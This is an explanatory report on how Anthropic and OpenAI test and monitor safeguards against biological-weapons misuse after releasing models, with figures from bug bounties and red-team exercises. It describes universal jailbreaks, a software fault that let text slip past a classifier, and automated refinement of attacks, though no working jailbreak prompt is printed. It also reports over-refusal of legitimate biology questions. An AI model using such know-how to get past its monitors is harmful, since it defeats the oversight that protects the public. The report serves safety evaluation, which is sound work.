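# Checking safeguards against dangerous content after an AI model is released

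## What the safeguards are and what checking them means

AI developers restrict what their models will say about a few subjects, including biological weapons. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects dangerous use of a model, such as training the model to refuse requests or closing a customer's account. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use several safeguards at once.

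Biological knowledge is hard to restrict because much of it is dual use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm. What a model has learned about pathogens helps it assist with vaccines but could also help somebody modify a dangerous microbe. Developers can filter the worst material out of the training data. But according to the *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, removing everything with a possible harmful use would make the model much less useful for medicine and science, and a model can still piece dangerous abilities together from harmless-looking material. Developers therefore rely more on controlling the model's answers.

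### One request and the layers it meets

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the layers of safeguards that would apply if a stranger asked the company's chatbot for step-by-step laboratory help with producing a dangerous virus.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, then reward answers chosen by human raters or by other AI systems applying written principles. A model trained this way should flatly refuse a request for help with a weapon. But many ordinary questions about virology, immunology and genetic engineering fall between a weapons request and a school essay. OpenAI trains its models to answer these at a high level and leave out the actionable steps and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. Honest students also get the less detailed answer, and OpenAI says it errs on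 the side of caution deliberately.

A known weakness of refusal training is that it changes how a model behaves without changing its underlying abilities. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works across a class of restricted requests, which makes it far more serious because whoever finds it can keep using it to ask for more. Developers patch the jailbreaks they learn of, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that patching can make a model so cautious that it declines legitimate medical questions.

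Developers add classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests to the model or its answers and flag or block those in a restricted area. An input classifier checks the user's request. An output classifier checks the answer, in some designs while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off midway. Some classifiers are general language models instructed to look for harmful content. Others, including Anthropic's, are trained specifically for the task, which takes more work to set up but usually costs less per message. The cheapest kind is the linear probe, which detects patterns in the main model's internal activity.

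Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. Any threshold leads to two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier blocks, such as a nursing student's question about how the measles vaccine works. A false negative is restricted content that the classifier lets through, as when a trial filter meant to block only the subject of cake lets a user get a sponge recipe. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A developer can deliberately set it so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, if they judge that refusing a student does less harm than informing a terrorist. A fallback makes false positives less harmful by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

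Because real misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of ten million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 of the dangerous requests, and the model would answer the other one. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

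At OpenAI, a block triggers an automated review, and human reviewers step in where needed. Later review of stored conversations can also find trouble in exchanges that never tripped a filter. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI research indicating that a successful weapons effort would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months. A single question may look like coursework even when the full sequence suggests a weapons project. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company said it needed "near perfection", with human monitoring and enforcement quickly catching whatever escapes automated detection.

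Such review requires stored conversations, which reduces users' privacy somewhat. Under zero data retention, where the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers, live classifiers can still act, but nobody can review the conversations afterward. Developers are still weighing privacy against review. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards.

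If the reviewers conclude that the stranger was seeking a weapon, OpenAI can suspend the account, investigate the person further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. How well a suspension works depends on how much the developer knows about who holds the account. Identity checks help, but they add friction, raise privacy concerns and do not always work. Developers can also use these checks to offer trusted access, which applies weaker safeguards to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, so that a vaccine laboratory can get answers the general public cannot.

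Developers stack these layers because each one misses some attacks. If refusal training, classifiers and later review each independently missed one attack in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three, but the figure would stay at one in ten if the same attacks defeated every layer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends layers whose failures are uncorrelated, but it names no best combination, because measuring resistance to new attacks is still a research problem. It also suggests that monitoring might in some cases work better in place of refusal than alongside it, because an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to change approach and become harder to detect.

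Nearly all of this assumes the developer runs the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, but the developer's classifiers, logs and accounts don't come with them. The new operator would have to build its own, and further training can remove the model's refusals.

### Uplift and capability thresholds

Developers reserve the strictest safeguards for models that would make a real difference to an attacker. This difference is usually called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by having non-experts draft plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and others with only a search engine. Specialists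 graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

How much AI models help novices with biological work varies widely with the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomized study of 153 people in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' laboratory work, although they made modest intermediate progress. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, by contrast, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Bad advice may partly explain the weak laboratory results. SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's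 *Our Picks*. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, so the laboratory trials are weak evidence that 2026 systems would help novices as little.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers set these levels in advance, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" in biology when it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

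Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two similar thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree with known kinds of weapon. It reaches the upper one if it could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon. For models at the lower threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and a continuing search for jailbreaks.

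Crossing a capability threshold changes what keeps the public safe. Below the threshold, the model is too weak to help much, so a broken safeguard does little harm. In April 2025 OpenAI said that its confidence had until then rested on its models' limitations. Above the threshold, a model no longer has those limitations, and the case for release depends on the safeguards. OpenAI described its biology measures in June 2025, when it expected its next models to reach the High level, and cited them as its precedent in 2026 when it faced the Critical level in cybersecurity.

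The threshold is imprecise because uplift depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, Gupta and colleagues with an ordinary search engine, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could cross one of these thresholds but not another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while less careful rivals proceed. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which each release adds only a little to what is already available.

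### Three questions that need different evidence

The question of whether a released model is safe combines three others: whether the model can produce dangerous content, whether the safeguards stop it from doing so under attack, and what real users are doing with it.

Developers can answer most, but not all, of the capability question before release, and they get a clearer answer by testing a version of the model that refuses less often. OpenAI concedes that its assessments rely on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real misuse.

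Red-teaming tests safeguards by having people or programs deliberately try to defeat them. It is hard to staff in biology because few people know both how to break a model and enough biology to judge whether the answer they extracted is dangerous. OpenAI pairs experts in the two fields for its most sophisticated tests. Many developers also give their testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, so that the tests are more likely to underestimate the safeguards than overestimate them.

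Even a good red-team result covers only what certain people managed in a certain number of hours. After release, neither the number of attackers nor their time is limited in this way, so whether the safeguards will hold remains an open question. A bug bounty continues the search by paying outsiders who find and report failures. Regression testing reruns old attacks on a new version to see whether fixed failures have returned. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, treats safeguard evaluation as separate from capability testing in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It has since worked on how to use test results to make a decision about release.

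A developer can learn how real people use its model only after releasing it. A staged release to a small group gives an early look, but no test team can imitate the mix of students, scientists, cranks and occasional criminals that a popular product attracts. The evidence comes from flagged conversations, reviewed samples and suspended accounts, and it is incomplete because a false negative raises no flag. If a developer reports three bans in a quarter, there may have been three dangerous users or thirty. One way to narrow this gap is to review stored conversations that no classifier flagged, which is a large part of the case for keeping logs.

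Tests of a model's abilities, tests of its safeguards and monitoring after release measure different things. A finding of little uplift is no evidence that a classifier works, and a month of monitoring that turns up little misuse does not show that the model is incapable of assisting it. Gupta and colleagues say that their pre-release findings informed decisions about safeguards and do not characterise the deployed model. The Frontier Model Forum likewise leaves both safeguard testing and monitoring after release out of its report on capability assessment. Readers tend to confuse these kinds of evidence when they appear together, as in a system card (or model card), the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safeguards.

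### What changes while the model's name stays the same

Pre-release test results describe one configuration on one date. A customer who picks the same model name six months later may get different behavior, even if the developer has not retrained the model.

The classifiers are the easiest part to change. A developer can retrain one, replace it or adjust its blocking threshold without changing the model itself, and users will notice only a change in which questions get through. Anthropic says the specifics of its protections may change, but commits to measures that are at least as robust and to publishing updates.

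The same model may also sit behind a chat application, a programming interface and another company's software, each with different storage rules and amounts of monitoring, so a test of the chat application does not show how the others behave. According to Chan and colleagues, software that lets a model plan, call outside programs and act on the results can make the system more capable than the model alone, and can enable help that the model alone would have withheld. A developer who adds such tools after testing has therefore changed the product, and its capabilities are again in question.

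Attackers improve after a model is released, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends tracking their sophistication during deployment because safeguards become less effective as new ways around them appear. The users also change, as access widens from early partners to the public, which makes monitoring harder, and some customers move to trusted access with looser rules. If a few hundred hospital laboratories sign up, their questions will be very different from those of the general public, and a classifier that worked tolerably on the public's questions can have a sharp rise in false positives even though the classifier itself has not changed.

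## Anthropic's biological classifiers: from trial to live traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers changed considerably from one test to the next. The company first tried a prototype on invited testers. It put a version covering chemical weapons on the open web in February 2025, began using another to guard Claude Opus 4 that May, and published figures for a redesigned system in January 2026. These were separate systems guarding different models, so a good result for one is only indirect evidence about the next.

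### From a list of rules to a classifier

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content a classifier should allow and the kinds it should block. The chemical-weapons version allows a model to explain high-school chemistry or list common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Listing allowed content keeps the classifier from learning to block anything that merely sounds like chemistry.

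A classifier learns from labelled examples, which the researchers generated with a helpful-only model, one trained to answer questions but not to refuse any. The model wrote questions for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and reworded this material, rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added ordinary harmless questions collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

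The researchers used these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. In training, the researchers compared the estimate at each token with the label of the whole answer, so that the classifier would learn to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. Because the system can't take back text the user has already read, they gradually shifted the training toward the highest estimate so far, which triggers the cut-off in use.

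The method is attractive because Anthropic can quickly cover a new kind of weapon or style of attack by editing the list and generating new examples.

### A clean trial of an impractical system

Anthropic ran the first large test as a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited actively took part. Each participant had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The top prize was $15,000. Testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

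For each question, the researchers listed the details that a helpful-only model usually gave, and a language model scored each tester's answer by how many of them it contained. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the helpful-only model's average score. A single jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions to count as universal, although Sharma and colleagues elsewhere define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries.

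None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the best tester reached six with all of their reports combined. The researchers also think that many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than they beat the classifiers, and that their answers were therefore less useful than one would expect from their scores.

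The "over 3,000 hours" in the headline result is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the testers' time from usage logs, calibrated against the testers' own reports. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

One report seemed to answer everything. The researchers did not count it because they traced it to a fault in the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report is fair when judging the classifier, but less fair when judging the whole system, since an attacker gets the same text whichever part fails.

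The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the goal itself, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Nine of the reports arguably did expose such gaps. The researchers' reply rests on their assumption that the attacker is a novice who can't check the answers and needs help at nearly every step of a long process. In their illustrative model, such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. But the model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the trial suggests otherwise. Four reports succeeded on the most resistant question, compared with more than thirty on the easiest. A partial jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who needs help with only two or three steps, if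 the safeguards are easy to get past on those steps.

The bigger problem was the effect on ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first when they set the thresholds, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. That rate was too high for a commercial product, and refusing so many requests also makes it easier to resist jailbreaks.

The researchers then built a more practical version, for chemical weapons only, with a longer list of allowed content and a smaller underlying model. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations) and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Automated attacks succeeded against it less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% when Claude relied on its training alone. No human testers had yet attacked this version. The paper's abstract gives the 0.38% figure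 within a few lines of the 3,000 hours of human testing, which were spent on the earlier version, so a reader could easily attribute both to one system.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to test a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, the 339 people who got past at least the first question made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours.

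Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two cleared every question but had no single technique that worked on all of them. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

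In a week, public participants found what the invited testers had failed to find in a comparable number of hours. The demonstration was easier to attack than a live product in some ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and says that on a live product it would have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. But the demonstration system was much closer than the prototype to something the company could sell, so its failure is more informative than the prototype's success.

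### What 3,000 hours without a success can prove

The clean trial had ruled out little. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after T hours without a success is 3/T. For 3,000 hours, the bound is one success per 1,000 hours.

The true rate could be far lower, but the trial's results are consistent with a rate as high as one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a million hours of similar attempts by the public would produce 1,000 successes. Most people who use Claude are not attacking it, and nobody outside the company knows how many hours people spend attacking a popular model each year. To rule out a rate above one success per million hours, testers would need to spend three million hours without a success, which is roughly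 1,500 years of full-time work for one person.

The demonstration's one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate of about 0.27 per 1,000 hours, well within the bound, so the result was not very surprising. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the demonstration system, a 3,000-hour trial would still have had about a 44% chance of finding no universal jailbreak.

Even this loose bound assumes that the rate is constant and that the testers resemble real attackers. Neither is true.

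The rate of success per hour of testing isn't constant, because people learn. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four people who cleared the demonstration needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. In the earlier trial, 183 active testers spent between 3,000 and 4,700 hours in total, an average of 16 to 26 hours each. The average tester therefore stopped well before the 33 hours that even the fastest person needed to clear the demonstration. Sixty people working for 50 hours each would also have spent 3,000 hours, but would have made a much harder test. Attackers also learn from one another, and a universal jailbreak that one person posts online can serve thousands of others who spent no time looking for one.

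Bounty testers get feedback and technical descriptions that a criminal would lack, but they tend to stop once they have earned the prize, and some attackers will have more skill, more time or better tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by better-equipped people. Anthropic gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute unprotected versions of its models, internal documentation and the classifiers' live scores. Working both before and after deployment, the testers found several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response to one of the jailbreaks, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built software that refined attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak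 into an effective universal one.

Few attackers will have that kind of access, but the government results show that the failures existed and that the number of hours spent in a bounty programme is weak evidence of how many remain.

### Live on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it required at the lower of its two capability thresholds. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. It applied the protections because it could no longer rule out that possibility and wanted to start learning from real use.

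At first the live classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that they might well be easier to beat than the ones outsiders had attacked for thousands of hours, because they were smaller and it had aimed for fewer false positives. Outsiders had tested the live classifiers only recently. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved its participants to Opus 4. The bounty and other red-teaming found several working jailbreaks. Most produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would give, and Anthropic said it had a remedy for each jailbreak.

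The automated results looked better. Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions in various known ways to make about 10,000 test prompts, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had survived the first trial. These tests are closer to regression testing than to red-teaming, so a high score is necessary but is only weak evidence that the classifiers will block a new attack.

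Anthropic assumed that someone would eventually get past its live classifiers, and planned for it. Slower, more powerful classifiers review stored conversations for jailbreaks that the live ones missed, as far as Anthropic's retention and privacy rules allow. The bounty continues, and hired investigators watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The company now counts jailbreaks that come from faults in the surrounding software as vulnerabilities, which it did not do in the first trial. It exempts customers with trusted access from some of the blocking but still monitors them.

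When a new jailbreak appears, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against it "within days to weeks", depending on how serious it is. A language model writes many variations on the attack, and the company retrains the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from the first trial, which it split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although putting one into service could take days. Because both halves came from the same trial, the later attacks were probably more like the earlier ones than attacks from outside the trial would be.

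The repair also raised the classifier's false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A classifier with a very low refusal rate on general traffic can still block about one in five of the questions that a biologist might ask.

With these measures in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic considers this tolerable because it expects a weapons project to need dozens of questions over weeks or months, so an attacker whose jailbreak stopped working within days would lose the model's help partway through. The argument's weak point, as the company admits, is that someone might get a good plan from the model quickly and then carry it out alone. The argument also depends on Anthropic hearing about the jailbreak. A person who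 finds one and tells nobody could keep using it for longer, and Anthropic responds only that this is unlikely because many other people are looking for jailbreaks.

Anthropic's second argument is that jailbreaking the classifiers usually makes the answers worse. It compared the winning answers from the demonstration with those of a helpful-only model, whose answers contained more detail on seven of the eight questions. On the eighth, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 points to 4.4. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the gap partly reflects when they chose to stop.

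Anthropic tested the same idea more directly in a small experiment. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that ran a known jailbreak for them. The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups, and those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet. The result is encouraging, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model. Anthropic also warns against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

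### The 2026 redesign and its figures on real traffic

Further testing showed that the original output classifier could miss harm that was obvious only from the question and answer together, because it received only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the original pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation. The new classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so the safeguard required 50% more computation.

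Anthropic reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that takes more computation. The first can flag exchanges liberally, because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little extra computing time and the user never notices. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes almost no computation to run. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with that of a conventional classifier. The combination did better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes, a property the Frontier Model Forum recommends for layered safeguards.

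The researchers tested each design in a bounty with eight questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Nine reports had met a similar standard in the first trial.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to last generation | Refusals on real traffic |
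|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The computing cost clearly fell. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row records only one high-risk attack. If the production version had been as easy to break as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The data show no real difference in robustness between the production version and the two-stage system. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In the new system's favour, its only high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, longer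 than the quickest find against any of the other designs.

No tester found a universal jailbreak of the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Calculated as before, the upper bound is about 1.7 per 1,000 hours, which is looser than in the first trial because the testers spent less time. According to a footnote, bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

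Jailbreaks also vary in how much they damage a model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. The model normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but its score dropped to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The researchers expect that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's accuracy.

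Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the production version of its classifier on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed live traffic without affecting what users saw. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries and puts the added computation at about 1%.

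Anthropic measured the 87% drop from the early chemical-weapons classifier's 0.38%. Measured from the last generation in the researchers' comparison, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about 32%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the production version does. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate, although dangerous requests are so rare that most of the 500 are probably harmless. The researchers also noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the conventional classifiers did, which the average doesn't show.

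Anthropic claimed in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and outsiders have little means of checking how long that remained true. As of March, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) paid up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of the classifiers on the company's most advanced model, tested with a private set of biological questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, including those the company has already fixed.

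## OpenAI's biological safeguards in ChatGPT after launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and, for the first time, treated a product as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The agent could browse websites, run code and read a user's files, so it could research a question over many steps and write up its findings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the High rating as a precaution, because its earlier models had already come close to the threshold and a series of small improvements could take a model past it, even if no single improvement looked important.

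A month before the launch, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company was less worried about completely new weapons than about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Outside tests gave some support for the precaution. SecureBio gave a helpful-only version of the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity specialists who tried the unguarded agent thought it could save a trained researcher days of work. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

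### Two monitors in series

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories. "Weaponization" is help unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" is help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating organism, even if the aim is a vaccine. "Low-risk dual use" is general explanation that would not let anyone carry out an experiment. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It planned a trusted access programme that would give approved customers detailed dual-use answers but still block weaponization.

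Two automated monitors check the agent's work at several points in each turn of a conversation:

1. A fast classifier decides whether the text is about biology. If it isn't, the check ends there.
2. If it is, a reasoning model, which is slower because it works through a problem before answering, decides which of the three categories the text belongs to and whether the user may see it.

The monitors run on all of the agent's traffic and scan the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answer.

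OpenAI reported how well each monitor did on its own test set. Recall is the share of relevant content that a classifier catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Monitor | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Examples resembling ordinary traffic, with automatically generated labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

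The difficult cases included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so its recall on plainly dangerous content is probably higher than 83.8%. But attackers will also look for difficult cases, and a new kind of attack could fool the monitor more often than the old ones. OpenAI favored high recall over precision, and warned that the monitors would sometimes block safe uses.

The reasoning monitor checks only content that the topic classifier has flagged, so the pair misses anything that either one misses. If both recall figures applied to the same dangerous requests, the pair would catch about 80% of them (0.960 × 0.838). The true figure may be higher, because the topic classifier can recognise a detailed answer about a pathogen as biology more easily than a passing remark about a pet.

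The model's own training serves as a backup to the monitors. Without the monitors, the agent answered safely 87.9% of the time on prompts written by experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates, and 96.9% of the time on a set of mostly dangerous prompts resembling real traffic. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the launch, called the training and the monitor "moderately robust" based on these numbers and warned that sophisticated users might well be more successful at getting past them.

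### The plan for what gets through

OpenAI's case for release therefore depended on catching users whom the monitors had failed to stop. People with expertise in biological threats help OpenAI review accounts. These reviews can lead to a ban or, in extreme cases, a report to the police. OpenAI also looks for banned users who return under other accounts.

OpenAI tested this process by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through it. The process queued every red-teamer active on those days for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. The test was useful but easy, because the red-teamers were attacking the system as hard as they could. It provides little evidence of whether reviewers would notice someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

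OpenAI set up what it calls a rapid remediation protocol for new jailbreaks. Reports come from a bug bounty, social media and other outside sites, and suspicious conversations in live traffic. A dedicated team checks that it can reproduce each jailbreak and that the monitors missed it. The team then patches the monitors, updates the content policy and the tests, and decides whether the model needs retraining. The system card gives no target repair time, whereas Anthropic aims for days to weeks.

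Before the launch, four rounds of testing by Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. The institute could see the content policy and the monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker could not. Also before the launch, sixteen expert red-teamers sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

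FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. It still found the agent harder to jailbreak for biology than comparable models.

OpenAI accepted that someone might find another universal jailbreak after the launch. It also accepted that users might briefly see restricted information in the running summary of the agent's steps before the monitors blocked the final answer, but it expected this information to lack the detail needed for harm.

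OpenAI's evidence was less convincing about a user who gathers harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions. OpenAI called this risk low based on an experiment in which non-specialists took hour-long written quizzes about two dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. An hour-long quiz also can't reproduce the risk in question, that someone could collect information over weeks.

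In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* (Teran), a consultant at NTI praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger. She thought the real test would come in the following months, and that perhaps the most critical question was how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop malicious users.

### What GPT-5 changed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the system card, the company again reported no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, and said it had applied the rating mainly to be ready for more capable updates.

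OpenAI reused the agent's monitors for GPT-5's reasoning versions without testing them again, and the card reprints the recall and precision figures from July. Those figures may not apply to GPT-5, because the unchanged monitors were now checking a different model's answers for a different mix of users.

OpenAI changed the model's training by adding "safe completions", a method that trains a model to give the most helpful answer it safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. Without the monitors, the main reasoning version gave safe answers to 92.1% of the red-teamers' prompts, up from the agent's 87.9%. It scored 95.7% on the prompts resembling real traffic, slightly below the agent's 96.9%.

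GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI can see the company's account but not necessarily the person typing, so it introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user. This lets OpenAI ban one person without cutting off the whole product. The identifier is optional at first, but OpenAI may revoke a developer's access if harmful requests continue and the developer still declines to use it. For suspicious users, OpenAI can hold back an answer until the monitor has checked it. OpenAI also screens answers to customers with zero data retention.

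Nineteen red-teamers with biology doctorates attacked GPT-5 through this interface for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information specific enough to be practically useful for a weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger exercise run by the testing company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 successful reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58, and that the grading had wrongly counted the other two as successes.

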